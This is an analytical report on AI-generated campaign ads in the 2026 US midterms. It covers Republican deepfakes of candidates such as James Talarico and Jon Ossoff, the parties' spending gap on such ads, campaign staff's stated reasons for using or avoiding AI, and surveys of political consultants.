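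However, AI makes footage cheaper, which should matter more to a poor campaign than to a group with tens of millions of dollars. Many of the best-known AI-generated ads came from candidates, including Paxton, Burt Jones and Crockett, and a party committee made the March deepfake of Talarico. Wesleyan's May and September releases break down AI-generated ads by party but not by type of sponsor, so they can't show whether groups were overrepresented.

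An extreme case gives a rough upper limit on how much of the gap the reliance on groups could explain. If only outside groups and jointly funded ads used AI, and the groups on both sides used it at the same rate, the Republican share of AI-ad spending would equal the Republican share of all the money that did not come from candidates' campaigns. In Ohio, Texas and Michigan together, that share was about 73 percent in early October, compared with 64 percent when candidates' own spending is included. These three races favoured Republicans more than Senate races did overall, but even there Republicans would have spent about $2.70 on AI-generated ads for each Democratic dollar, compared with an actual figure of at least $7.30.

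## What the ads showed

Wesleyan's May and September releases describe only one of the ads on its list, the Maine ad with Barack Obama. Reporters and fact-checkers have described about two dozen others. They tended to pick striking ads or ones whose targets had complained, and they covered Texas far more than any other state. At least ten of the ads are about one candidate, James Talarico. These examples are good evidence of what campaigns did with AI, but not of how often they did it.

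### Republican ads about James Talarico

As soon as Talarico won the Democratic nomination in March, Republicans began circulating his old remarks on race, gender and religion, especially his 2021 statement that "God is nonbinary", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Several sponsors then used AI to depict him saying versions of these remarks.

The National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC) was first, with an 85-second online ad on 11 March. A lifelike Talarico looks into the camera and reads from posts he wrote in 2021 and one from 2013 about attending a Planned Parenthood march as a teenager. The posts are real, but the ad also has him comment on them. In the NRSC's published transcript, he says "So true, so true" after a line about radicalised white men, and "Should have been a preacher" after another post. CNN's Dale, in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico*, found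 no evidence that Talarico had made such comments.

A source familiar with the committee's thinking told Dale that the ad merely visualised "Talarico's real words", but had no comment on the additions. These last only a few seconds, but they make Talarico appear still delighted with something he posted five years ago.

A narrator calls the ad a "dramatic reading" at the start and end. The words "AI GENERATED" appear in a bottom corner for almost the whole ad, in small, mostly faint type. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Dale that he missed the label the first time he watched and that most people wouldn't immediately know the video was fake. Talarico's spokesman, JT Ennis, accused his opponents of making deepfakes to mislead Texans.

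The next set of ads went much further. On 9 June Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit aligned with Trump, announced the ad in which Talarico wears a dress and sings a parody of "My Favorite Things" from *The Sound of Music*. Both the performance and the words in the 15-second ad are invented. It was one of six AI-generated ads about him that the group posted within days. Tuquero (2026) checked the six ads for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*.

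The song has Talarico celebrate "changing the gender of all your offspring". The day before the ad came out, he said in an interview that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. Tuquero traced the group's claim that he "loves trans children" to a 2023 podcast, where he was asked what he loved besides family and friends. He mentioned the trans children who came to the state Capitol to argue for their own rights.

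Another of the six ads shows Talarico at the border fence, rolling out a mat that reads "Everybody is welcome" for a cheering group of men with tattoos and guns. He had said the border should have a giant welcome mat "and a lock on the door", but the ad leaves out the lock. PolitiFact had faulted a Paxton ad for the same omission in May. Cutting the quotation short did not require AI, but AI added the armed men.

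The six ads had appeared on Facebook users' screens about 1.4 million times by 22 June. Fewer people than that probably saw them there, since one person can see an ad several times. Common Dreams (2026) quoted a technology journalist who called the song an example of "undisclosed" AI advertising and wanted it banned. Citizens for Sanity didn't answer Tuquero's questions. Ennis said Paxton and special interests were distorting Talarico's likeness because they couldn't rely on facts.

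Another conservative organisation made an AI-generated ad showing Talarico as a doctor performing gender transition surgery on children, according to The Advocate's *Ken Paxton's new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026). The event is invented and contradicts his stated position.

### Paxton's ad and the fact-checks

Paxton's own campaign released its ad, "King James", in early September to coincide with a Republican convention in Dallas, according to the San Antonio Current. An AI-generated Talarico sits at a desk rewriting the Book of Genesis. He says that God was nonbinary and created six genders, calls Jesus a "radical feminist" and describes himself as "a Christian who hates Christianity". He ends by drawing his own face, with a crown, in crayon on an open Bible. Paxton then appears and says he approved the message.

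Gore (2026), in *Paxton's AI-Heavy Ad Leaves Out Context of Talarico Remarks About Christianity*, wrote for FactCheck.org that the fake Talarico repeats several statements the real one made, but that some are missing their context. Axios and The Advocate add that the campaign also changed some of the wording. These criticisms are compatible, because the ad treats different remarks differently:

- **"A Christian who hates Christianity."** Talarico did describe himself this way, in a podcast interview from March 2021, according to The Washington Times (2026). The ad omits his explanation that he kept returning to the faith because he found the teachings of Jesus more radical than any political or economic philosophy.
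- **"God was nonbinary."** He did say that God is nonbinary, and later explained that he meant God transcends gender. Paxton's campaign turned this into the opening of a new Bible.
- **"Six genders."** This comes from a 2021 debate in the state legislature, where Talarico was talking about chromosomes and the biology of sex. The line about God creating six genders is the campaign's.

The ads also present the nonbinary remark in different ways. In the NRSC's version, Talarico reads it from a post, as something he told Christians about his own faith. Citizens for Sanity puts it on a sign around the neck of a dishevelled street preacher, and Paxton's ad presents it as scripture.

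Dale Leal called the Bible scene implausible, and it is hard to imagine anyone believing that Talarico filmed it. But recognising the scene as fake doesn't help a viewer work out which words are his. The notice 20 seconds in doesn't help much either, since it refers only to "certain video content" coming from AI. The NRSC's label has the same weakness, because it covers both the real posts and the invented comments.

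Talarico replied that he had tried to ban AI deepfakes through legislation "because they are misleading", Rogelberg reported. He later answered the attacks in his own ads (Shuham, 2026, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*). The Paxton campaign did not respond when The Advocate asked why it hadn't used real footage.

### Other Republican ads about Democrats

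The NRSC used the same approach in Maine in April, against the Democratic Senate candidate Graham Platner. Its ad shows an AI-made, shirtless Platner reading Reddit posts he wrote 10 to 15 years earlier, according to the Bangor Daily News (2026). Platner has said he regrets the posts and wrote them to provoke people. He responded to the ad by warning that campaigns would abuse AI and use it as a weapon. Axios reported that by mid-April the committee had made more than half a dozen AI-generated ads against Democrats, including a video-game ad about the party's Senate candidates in Michigan.

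Mike Collins is a Republican congressman seeking to challenge Senator Jon Ossoff in Georgia. His campaign's deepfake shows Ossoff saying that he has just voted to keep the government shut down and wouldn't know whether this hurts farmers, because "I've only seen a farm on Instagram". The quotation is made up, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). A spokesperson for Collins said the campaign would be "at the forefront" of new tactics for getting past a lopsided news media.

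The Ossoff ad is probably the most likely of these to mislead, because a senator talking about a vote is an ordinary sight and nothing in the scene is as absurd as a crayon or a costume. Ossoff's campaign declined to comment on the video. Days later, when *The Atlanta Journal-Constitution* asked whether the campaign would commit to not using deepfakes that fabricate an opponent's words, it said yes.

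In Virginia, the Loudoun County Republican committee released three AI-generated ads in February attacking Governor Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat who had taken office in January. One mixes real footage of her reply to Trump's State of the Union address with fake clips in which she promises "commie socialist Marxism". The wording is too crude to fool many people, but the real footage makes the fake clips harder to dismiss. Spanberger wasn't on the ballot in 2026, so the ads may not count as midterm advertising.

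Other ads were closer to sketch comedy. Over Labor Day weekend, Dan Patrick, the lieutenant governor of Texas, posted one about three Democrats at college football games. In it, his opponent, Vikki Goodwin, proposes taxes on brisket and happiness. Gina Hinojosa, the candidate for governor, demands permits for fans' finger guns, and Talarico eats tofu. Goodwin told the San Antonio Current that such ads make it harder to tell fact from fiction and that she had no need for "negative AI ads". She added that Democratic colleagues had told the University of Texas that Patrick was using its brand without written consent.

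In New York, state Democrats asked election officials to investigate an AI-generated ad from a Republican campaign for governor because it allegedly lacked a legally required label. The Republican called the ad satire, Axios reported. Lockwood used the same defence in Oregon.

### Republican ads about other Republicans

The party's share of the list also includes Republicans' attacks on each other in primaries. The clearest example is the primary in Kentucky's fourth congressional district, which drew $33 million of advertising. One ad showed deepfakes of the incumbent, Thomas Massie, dining, checking into a hotel and holding hands with the Democratic congresswomen Ilhan Omar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Ads supporting Massie showed an elephant with Trump-like hair and a MAGA cap, and showed his challenger, Ed Gallrein, abandoning Trump in a foxhole, according to Axios. Gallrein, whom Trump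 had endorsed, won on 19 May.

Like the invented date, two other ads tell Republican voters that a Republican is too friendly with Democrats. In Maine, an ad in the race for governor shows Obama patting a Republican candidate on the back. Wesleyan names neither the candidate nor the sponsor. In mid-January, during the Texas Senate primary, Paxton released an ad in which Senator John Cornyn dances with Jasmine Crockett, then a Democratic candidate for the same seat. The sponsors of all three ads may have lacked real footage that made the point as vividly.

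Paxton's dancing ad had some basis in fact. Paxton said Cornyn had called Crockett his "dance partner" and she had called Cornyn her "best partner" in the Senate. A notice in small type at the end said the AI content was satire and did not represent real events. The Texas Tribune said the ad clearly looked like animation, with unnatural movements and faceless people in the background. Crockett's campaign objected to the message rather than the technology, saying Paxton was attacking her for working with Republicans on opioids and hunger.

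Cornyn's campaign used AI against both of his main rivals. On 21 January it posted a video that portrayed Congressman Wesley Hunt as a "show dog", with fake scenes of him holding a Pomeranian and no AI notice. It answered Paxton's dancing ad with one in which an AI-made Paxton drives a convertible with women labelled "Mistress #1" and "Mistress #2". The scene is invented but alludes to allegations of infidelity that had followed Paxton for some time. The Daily Signal's *Artificial Intelligence Is Taking Over Political Campaigns* reports that the B-52s objected to an AI-generated Cornyn attack on Paxton and demanded that the campaign stop using their song "Love Shack".

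Some ads made with AI in Georgia's primary for governor were political cartoons in video form. Brad Raffensperger used AI in several ads to show his Republican opponents firing guns wildly in the air and fighting each other with padded poles. Burt Jones's ad with the hot-air balloon also shows his opponent, Rick Jackson, shovelling money into a furnace.

Candidates in much smaller races also used AI. Kat Wall, a Republican candidate for the Texas House, made a fake YouTube video with cloned voices and deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping to present her Republican opponent, Angelia Orr, as an ally of foreign adversaries. The narrator says at the end that it is a parody made with AI. Wall's spokesperson told The Texas Tribune that the campaign used AI only for points it could prove with documents, which it cited for viewers. Documents could hardly support a scene with Putin, though they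 can support a claim about Orr's voting record.

Wesleyan's May and September releases don't separate primary ads from general-election ads, so they don't show how many of the Republican ads attacked other Republicans. The proportion could have been large in May, when the list had only about 23 Republican ads. But Republican sponsors also paid for about 47 of the 56 ads that Wesleyan added between early September and 11 October, and most of the 56 were probably new. If primaries had been the main reason for the gap, the Republican share should have dropped once they were over.

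### Democratic and non-party ads

The October list had about 26 Democratic ads. Press reports identify only three campaign ads likely to be among them, by Jasmine Crockett, Harry Dunn and Jesse Jackson Jr.

Crockett's ad, released on 8 February during the Texas Senate primary, presents her as a champion of Texans' votes and rights. The last image shows her amid a giant crowd. The Texas Tribune checked the image with Gemini, Google's chatbot, which identified it as made with Google's AI. Some of the faces and bodies in the crowd are also blurred, while Crockett and the people next to her are sharp. The newspaper did not say for certain that the image was AI-generated.

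Crockett's campaign replied that the ad had taken "hundreds of hours of real craft" and union labour, but did not say whether it had used AI. In June Axios reported as fact that she had used AI to inflate the crowd. That is probably right, but the only public evidence is the result from a detection tool that can make mistakes, some blurry faces and the campaign's non-answer.

Crockett also posted an AI-generated video in December 2025 that shows her as a baby accusing a baby Trump of rigging Texas elections. It came from Diaper Diplomacy, a YouTube channel that depicts public figures as children, and YouTube labelled it as altered or synthetic. The video attacks a real opponent, but in a cartoonish way. It may have been only a social media post, which Wesleyan would not have counted unless someone paid to promote it.

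Dunn was running for Congress in Maryland's fifth district. His ad includes a brief shot of AI-generated men in suits labelled "Crypto" and "AIPAC", the pro-Israel lobbying group, tossing golden basketballs at a carnival free-throw game. The pro-cryptocurrency group Protect Progress had been spending money in the district in May. The shot attacks interest groups and doesn't show a real person. Jackson's ad promotes him with an endorsement in the restored voice of Bobby Rush, who supported him.

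Little is known about the other 23 or so. The 18 Democratic ads on Wesleyan's September list had cost about $11 million to show, so not all of the 23 were cheap online experiments. If one had attributed invented words to a Republican senator, the senator would have had good reason to complain, and reporters would probably have covered it. Most of the unreported ads therefore probably contain milder material, such as generated backgrounds or symbolic figures. This inference rests on the lack of coverage, and the national press could easily have missed a local dispute.

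Democrats have also made harsher AI videos outside midterm advertising. Reuters called California Governor Gavin Newsom the party's most notable user of AI-generated video. One of his posts shows Trump and senior officials crying in handcuffs. Dale described much of Newsom's AI content as clearly fake and satirical. The Democratic Party's national campaign committees had not copied the NRSC's approach by late March, according to Reuters.

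Even less is known about the 16 or so ads on the October list from issue groups and independent candidates. The best-documented case of an independent using AI is from the 2025 race for mayor of New York, when Andrew Cuomo, a former Democrat, ran an AI-generated ad showing himself as a subway conductor, a stockbroker and a window washer. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) reports that Cuomo also drew criticism for AI-generated ads about his opponent Zohran Mamdani, and that Spencer Pratt shared many of his fans' AI videos on his own social media pages.

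### Purpose and realism

The table compares some of the better-documented ads from midterm campaigns.

| Ad | Side | Purpose | Real people imitated with AI | What was invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talarico reads his posts | Republican | Attack | Talarico | The reading and his comments |
| Platner reads his posts | Republican | Attack | Platner | The reading |
| Ossoff on the shutdown | Republican | Attack | Ossoff | The scene and the words |
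| Talarico sings | Republican | Attack | Talarico | The scene and the words |
| Talarico rewrites Genesis | Republican | Attack | Talarico | The scene and some of the wording |
| Cornyn dances with Crockett | Republican | Attack | Cornyn and Crockett | The scene |
| Hunt as a show dog | Republican | Attack | Hunt | The scene |
| Crockett's crowd | Democratic | Promotion | None | Probably some or all of the crowd |
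| Dunn's carnival game | Democratic | Attack on interest groups | None | The scene |
| Rush endorses Jackson | Democratic | Promotion | Rush (voice only) | The restored sound of his voice |

All the Republican ads described here are attacks, and nearly all imitate a real opponent. Two of the three Democratic ads promote a candidate, and the third attacks without imitating anyone. This pattern fits the *Washington Examiner*'s observation about attack ads, since Republicans were making most of the ads.

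The parties differ less clearly in how realistic their ads are. Republican ads range from Raffensperger's brawling candidates to the Ossoff video, which could pass for a real clip. Among Democratic ads, Dunn's basketball players are plainly symbolic, while Crockett's crowd could easily pass for a real one. The clearest difference is that Republicans made several realistic fakes of an opponent speaking, while reporters have not described any from a Democratic midterm campaign.

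Democrats have not always avoided such fakes. In 2024 a consultant working for Dean Phillips, who was running for the Democratic presidential nomination, hired someone to clone President Biden's voice for a robocall urging people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The year before, Ron DeSantis's Republican presidential campaign had posted fake images of Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the former government health official, among real ones. Dale cites both as cases in which the people responsible didn't disclose that they had used AI.

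The contrast in purpose is also less certain than the table makes it look, because reporters have described only a small fraction of the roughly 178 Republican ads on the October list. Some of the rest could well be positive ads.

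## What campaign staff said about using or avoiding AI

Most of the reasons campaigns gave for using or avoiding AI appeared in five news reports: Reuters on 28 March, Axios in April, The Washington Post on 30 September and 24 October, and The New York Times on 16 October. Only about four named Republicans defended their party's AI-generated ads: a Senate candidate, a party committee's communications director, a strategist and a campaign spokesman. More Democrats spoke on the record, but many work for training groups, consulting firms or advocacy groups rather than for candidates. These dozen or so people are too few to represent the two parties.

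Most of the staff also spoke after the ads had run, often to answer criticism, so their reasons may be justifications that nobody had in mind when the campaign decided whether to use AI. Reasons recorded beforehand are better evidence, but there are few of them.

### Cost, speed and invented scenes

Republicans told Axios that AI-generated ads were cheaper and easier to make than traditional commercials. Brady Smith, a national Republican strategist, told Reuters that the technology was cheap enough for local party groups and candidates for minor offices. The three ads from the Republican committee in Loudoun County, Virginia, are consistent with his account.

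Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, had posted at least 22 AI attack ads since April, or nearly one a week, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026), which summarises the *Times* report. A campaign that had to hire actors and a film crew would struggle to keep up that pace. In one of Blakeman's ads, Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, sell a "political delusion pill".

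Low cost is a less convincing reason for using AI in the big television ads. Republican sponsors spent an average of about $680,000 to air each ad, so they could probably have paid for a conventional shoot. Cheap production is a good reason for campaigns in general to use AI, but Democrats could have saved money the same way, so it doesn't explain why Republicans ran about seven times as many of these ads.

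Sponsors of expensive ads may have been drawn to AI because it can put an opponent in any scene they like. In April, a Republican super PAC released an ad about Sherrod Brown, a former Ohio senator running to return to the Senate. In the ad, a lifelike Brown lingers at the end of a birthday party, stabs at the leftover cake and slips a noisemaker into his pocket. Michael Franz of Wesleyan said the ad made him think "you could do a lot with a candidate that you're running against", as Shuham reported in *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?* (2026).

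The *Times* similarly reported that AI let Republicans show their opponents next to polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton, according to an excerpt in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). In Oklahoma, a group called Make Oklahoma Great Again spent more than $200,000 on television time for an ad that showed the Democratic candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Clinton.

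But this explanation comes from an academic and a newspaper. None of the Republicans quoted by name said they used AI because it could show things that never happened. That may well have been one of their reasons, but it would have been awkward to tell a reporter.

### The White House's example

Georgia congressman Mike Collins defended his campaign's November 2025 deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff by citing the Trump White House's example, a reason that applies only to Republicans. "Our team is doing it just like the White House," he said, Axios reported. By the time he said this, the White House had posted scores of AI-generated videos and memes that mocked protesters and other targets or promoted the Iran war. Reuters and Axios both described Republican campaigns as following its lead.

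Collins was still seeking his party's nomination when Axios published the remark, so he had good reason to compare himself to Trump whether or not the White House had inspired the ad. The comparison also made it harder for other Republicans to criticise him. His spokesperson had given Reuters a different explanation, saying the campaign wanted new ways around a lopsided news media. Both explanations may be true, but neither shows what the team was thinking when it made the ad.

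Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign posted fake images of Trump in 2023, while Trump was out of office, so the White House did not introduce the practice to Republican politics. The White House could still have made such material seem normal, and a candidate who copied Trump had little to fear from Trump's supporters.

Governor Gavin Newsom of California set a prominent example for Democrats, but their national campaign committees had not followed it by late March. A governor has much less influence over a party's candidates than a president does, but the contrast still suggests that Republican campaigns were already more willing to use AI than Democratic ones, and that the White House's example reinforced this.

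### "Own words" and parody

Joanna Rodriguez, communications director of the National Republican Senatorial Committee, defended the committee's deepfake of James Talarico by telling Reuters in March that Democrats were "panicking after seeing and hearing James Talarico's own words".

Talarico did write the posts, so the defence is partly fair. But "seeing and hearing" describes the part the committee made up, since it used AI to create the reading and added its own comments. Rodriguez's answer also doesn't explain why the ad needed a deepfake. A narrator could have given voters the same facts by reading the posts over a photograph. Presumably the committee thought a beaming Talarico would make a stronger impression.

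The defence doesn't work for ads with invented words, such as Collins's video of Ossoff or the one in which Talarico sings.

On 19 September Vikki Goodwin, Dan Patrick's opponent in Texas, filed a police report about a video from his campaign that shows her at a football game. She said it broke the state's 2019 law on deepfakes, which covers the 30 days before an election. Allen Blakemore, a spokesman for Patrick, told the *Times* that the campaign's videos were parodies and that it had published none of them in that period.

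Blakemore seems to be right about the dates if the 30 days are counted back from election day, because Patrick posted the video over Labor Day weekend, about eight weeks before the vote. But Goodwin may have been counting from the start of early voting, since it began on 19 October, exactly 30 days after she filed her report. The videos later disappeared from Patrick's X account. Goodwin's communications director, Sophia Mirto, told Shuham that this "seems like admission of guilt", though a campaign might also delete a video to avoid a legal fight.

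The two defences are hard to combine because Rodriguez wanted viewers to take the words in the committee's ad as genuine, while Blakemore's argument depends on viewers not taking the scene seriously. Neither defence fully covers an ad that mixes real quotations with invented ones, as Paxton's Bible ad does.

Citizens for Sanity and Paxton's campaign did not answer reporters' questions about their ads against Talarico. In Ohio, the campaign of Senator Jon Husted, Brown's opponent, declined to comment on "ads from outside groups". A candidate can benefit from a super PAC's deepfake without having to explain it, and the groups rarely gave interviews. Republicans' public explanations for using AI are therefore scarcest from outside groups, which paid for most of the advertising in the biggest Senate races.

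### Warnings from operatives and the argument over disclaimers

Some political operatives told Axios in April that AI-generated ads were risky, especially deepfakes. They said most voters could now tell what was real, so a campaign that tried to mislead them risked losing support. Even a harmless ad might annoy people tired of AI "slop" in their social media feeds.

Axios did not name these operatives or identify their party. Its article was mainly about Republican campaigns, so some of the operatives were probably Republicans, but no Republican seems to have made the warning publicly. The strategists who told Reuters that AI videos could persuade voters and save time and money also said campaigns should use them ethically. Reuters didn't give their party either. Any private doubts had little visible effect, since Republican sponsors kept releasing new AI-generated ads until the election.

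Julie Sweet of the American Association of Political Consultants, a trade group whose members work for both parties, said that an AI disclaimer could make an honest ad look untrustworthy. According to Raw Story, the association was pressing for a federal standard that would replace state rules and require labels only for AI content that was "deceptive".

Sweet's argument is reasonable for an ad with two seconds of generated stock footage. It also gives campaigns of either party a reason not to mention their use of AI, and consultants an interest in how lawmakers define "deceptive". The committee behind the Talarico ad could say the posts were real and no label was necessary.

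### Why Democrats said they held back

Kelly Dietrich, founder of the National Democratic Training Committee, told Shuham for the *Post*'s October report that Democrats wanted to deliver their message "in a way that is true and honest". "Republicans just want to win," he added. The remark is weak evidence on its own, because Dietrich trains Democratic candidates and made it ten days before an election.

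However, Dietrich's group had already taken this position in the summer of 2025, when it launched a course called "AI for Progressive Campaigns". The course advises against making fake videos of opponents because they undermine "democratic discourse and voter trust". It came out before Collins's deepfake of Ossoff and the 2026 ads, so the group did not invent the objection to explain why Democrats had fewer AI-generated ads. More than 1,000 people have taken the course, a modest number for a national party, and nobody has shown how many of them followed the advice.

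Ossoff's campaign also committed itself early. Days after Collins's video, it promised not to use misleading deepfakes of opponents, which left it free to use AI for other things, such as background footage.

Other Democrats gave more practical reasons. Valentina Perez, a senior vice president at the Democratic ad firm GMMB, said the firm asks clients to consider whether obvious AI would undercut an ad's message. That advice leaves room for AI that viewers won't notice. Several strategists and advisers told the *Post* that voters' concerns about the cost of living, corporate power and authenticity outweighed any advantage Republicans might get from synthetic video.

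Karthik Ganapathy, co-founder of the Democratic political action committee Tomorrow Together, attributed the caution to economic anxiety. He said many Americans felt they were "on the losing side" of AI because it might eliminate jobs or let insurers deny claims automatically. He thought people feared that only a few billionaires would benefit, rather than opposing the technology itself. His group campaigns for limits on AI, so he had an interest in describing voters this way.

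Travis Ridout of Wesleyan, who studies campaigns but doesn't run them, thought Democrats also had to worry about looking hypocritical. He told Raw Story that they faced "more reputational risk when using a tool that they are arguing should be regulated". This concern applies much more to Democrats than to Republicans, so it could help explain why the parties differ in their use of AI.

It's hard to tell from the ads whether principle or fear of backlash mattered more, because either would lead a campaign to avoid deepfakes of its opponents. The two motives would lead to different choices when a campaign could mislead voters without getting caught. The enlarged crowd in Jasmine Crockett's ad may be such a case. If AI did enlarge it, as seems likely, her campaign was willing to mislead viewers but unwilling to say how it had done so. That fits fear of exposure better than principle, though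 it is only one ad.

### Privacy, jobs and the Democratic National Committee's rules

Democrats' other reasons had more to do with office work than with ads. Axios reported in April that many Democratic operatives were wary of AI's privacy risks and worried about how it could affect their jobs. Campaigns hold a lot of personal data on voters and donors, so it matters which companies' tools the staff use. But generating a street scene for an ad does not require giving the software a donor list.

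The Democratic National Committee (DNC), the party's central organisation, barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but let them use Google's Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks. A DNC official told Axios that a new policy allowed Gemini because it worked well with the committee's existing tools, and that staff had used AI more in 2026 under the policy.

These rules explain very little of the gap in ads because they apply to the DNC's own staff, while candidates, super PACs and the firms they hire make most of the ads. The rules also limit which tools staff can use, rather than whether they can use AI, and Google makes image generators too. The policy is better evidence that party leaders are cautious about AI. By comparison, the Republican senatorial committee told Axios that it used AI to make ads, analyse data and find new small donors.

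Democrats used AI quite a lot behind the scenes. About 200 campaigns, from federal races down to school boards, used a tool called CampSight to monitor the answers chatbots gave voters about their candidates, according to Shuham. The tool also advises campaigns on how to improve those answers, for example by putting full policy proposals on their websites. The advocacy arm of Run for Something, a progressive group, operates CampSight. The group's chief technology officer, Jordan Haines, said chatbots' answers were influencing how candidates thought and wrote about their positions.

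Jonathan Barnes, who runs the Democratic fundraising firm Authentic, said AI could draft a fundraising email as soon as news broke. People used to do all of that work, so the worry about jobs was reasonable. His firm also tested AI that simulated small donors' reactions to fundraising emails, but dropped the tool because the simulated reactions relied on stereotypes about "coastal folks and people of color". Republicans who had used a similar product, Aaru, told Axios that it modelled local voters well and was much faster and cheaper than a traditional poll.

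Democrats' stated objections were therefore mainly to AI content that voters would see, especially fake videos of opponents. Dietrich was enthusiastic about other uses. His group's 2025 course compared AI tools to "a very capable intern", and a year later he said campaigns now had "a really good deputy".

### Whether Democrats thought they were falling behind

It is hard to find Democrats who complained publicly that their party was giving up an advantage on AI-generated ads, as some might have done if they believed the ads worked. The Democratic strategist Larry Huynh came closest when he told Axios in April that many Democrats used AI but that there was "a lot of skepticism". He did not see the same level of skepticism among Republicans, but he did not say that Democrats should copy Republican ads.

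Franz, who is not a party strategist, thought after watching the birthday party ad that Democrats might eventually change their minds and find AI too compelling to ignore, even at the risk of a backlash. "Persuasion is often tied to the emotional punch in an ad," he told Shuham in September.

The lack of public complaints doesn't prove that Democrats agreed with each other. A consultant who wanted to make deepfakes would have had little to gain by saying so while the party was attacking Republicans for them. Such arguments are more likely to come out after an election, especially a defeat.

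### Not using AI as a campaign message

By autumn, some Democrats were citing their avoidance of AI as a reason to vote for them. Talarico, the main target of Republican deepfakes, went furthest. A few days after Paxton released his Bible ad in September, Talarico said on Instagram that his opponents had no real attacks, so they were "firing up their data centers and making up fake ones".

Talarico followed this with a television ad, which was on the air by 2 October according to posts reproduced in Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026). In it, he walks through a dimly lit warehouse where rows of televisions play the attack ads. He accuses Paxton of lying about his record and "even making fake AI videos of me". He says he is not a member of the Chinese Communist Party and does not support sex change surgery for children. He adds that he doesn't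 need AI because "the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough".

In a second ad, posted on 12 October, Talarico accuses Paxton of "selling off Texas" to data centres, the large computing sites that run AI and other online services. He claims that the industry funds Paxton and gets tax breaks while residents pay the bill. The ad is labelled "Made by humans, not AI", though no outside body certified this. The label suited the subject, since AI-generated footage would have made an ad against data centres look foolish.

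Talarico was fair to call the videos fake, but in his Instagram remark he took that to mean the attacks in them were made up too. Some of the attacks used things he had really written or said, including the posts in the Senate committee's ad. Rodriguez treated that ad as genuine because the posts were real.

Other Democrats made the same accusation of dishonesty. Ossoff's campaign called Collins's video deceptive and said that "Georgians don't take well to people who lie to them". In Ohio, Brown's spokesperson, Lauren Chou, accused Husted's allies of "literally resorting to false advertisements with fake images". Brown was also campaigning against new data centres and called Husted a "point guy" for building them. Husted's campaign replied that data centres should remain a local decision and pointed to the senator's proposal on their energy use.

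Democrats disagreed about how far to take this. *Consultants Urge Democrats to Dodge AI Debate* (Goddard, 2026) cites a 17 September *Politico* report that Democratic consultants were privately urging candidates in competitive seats to avoid talking about AI regulation. The advice came from strategists in three of the most closely fought House races, who feared that wealthy technology groups would spend heavily against their candidates. The strategists who spoke to the *Post* were thinking about voters instead. A candidate who followed the advice could still attack a deepfake as a lie, but would have had trouble making AI itself an issue.

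Five days before the election, Ganapathy's group, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million of ads against four House Republicans in Wisconsin, Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan, Curi reported in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (2026). The ads attacked them for voting in May 2025 to block states from regulating AI for ten years. The four had voted for a budget bill that contained the ban, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1 that July. The group chose this attack because its own polls suggested that voters cared more about the ban on state rules than about data centres, which Talarico and Brown had emphasised.

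## What surveys of consultants and voters found

Surveys reach many more people than the dozen or so campaign staff who explained their choices to reporters. They can also test two explanations for why Republicans ran more AI-generated ads: that Republicans adopted AI faster, and that Democrats had more to fear from their own voters.

### How often consultants used AI

The main evidence on adoption comes from the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), the trade group that wants labels only for deceptive AI content. Two polling firms surveyed its members online from 7 to 15 March 2026 and got 213 responses. AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026) reports that 83 percent of respondents personally used AI tools for work at least weekly, up from 59 percent a year earlier. Nearly half used them several times a day, about twice the share a year earlier.

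The real increase may have been a little smaller. The earlier survey ran from 22 April to 4 May 2025, and 61 of its 200 respondents were lapsed members (AAPC Foundation, 2025). They may have been doing less campaign work and so had less use for the tools.

Republican consultants used AI more than Democratic ones in both years. The table also shows how the two groups viewed AI in campaigns.

| AAPC survey | Democrats | Republicans | Difference |
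|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI daily, 2025 | 28% | 44% | 16 points |
| Used AI daily, 2026 | 49% | 64% | 15 points |
| Found AI very effective in their work, 2026 | 31% | 40% | 9 points |
| Thought AI's recent role in campaigns was mostly positive, 2026 | 21% | 56% | 35 points |
| Wanted more government regulation of AI in campaigns, 2026 | 82% | 53% | 29 points |

Democrats and Republicans each made up 45 percent of the 2026 sample, or about 96 people each. With groups that small, the true difference in daily use could be from about 1 to 29 percentage points, even if the respondents were a random sample of the profession. But the 2025 survey found almost the same difference, so the difference is probably real.

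Democratic consultants' lower use of AI doesn't seem to reflect a general reluctance among Democrats to use the technology. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis used a Gallup panel of American workers and found that 27.8 percent of Democrats used AI at work weekly or daily in late 2025, compared with 22.5 percent of Republicans. The difference disappeared once they allowed for education, industry and occupation. Something about campaign work, such as clients' wishes or the party's position on AI, therefore probably held the consultants back.

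### Why adoption doesn't account for the ads

In 2026, Republican consultants were about 1.3 times as likely as Democratic ones to use AI daily. Of the two parties' 204 ads on Wesleyan's October list, about 178 were Republican and 26 Democratic. If the ads had been split in proportion to consultants' rates of daily AI use, about 116 would have been Republican and 88 Democratic.

Republicans' higher overall ad spending and the difference in daily AI use don't fully explain the gap in spending on AI-generated ads. Together, they would result in Republicans spending about $1.80 on these ads for every Democratic dollar, about a quarter of the actual figure.

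This comparison is rough because consultants who use AI daily may not use it to make ads. Only 26 percent of respondents to the 2026 survey did media consulting, and 41 percent did digital work. Asked where AI had helped most, respondents most often named drafting proposals and other internal documents (38 percent) and summarising large amounts of text (37 percent). Roughly one in seven mentioned creative content such as videos, graphics and ad copy.

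The survey's few details on design software also suggest that access to the tools was not the obstacle. Sixteen percent of Democrats and 17 percent of Republicans used the AI features in Canva, a graphic design program. The gap was much wider for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which 25 percent of Republicans and 5 percent of Democrats used. Grok can also make images, but the AAPC figures don't show what the consultants used it for.

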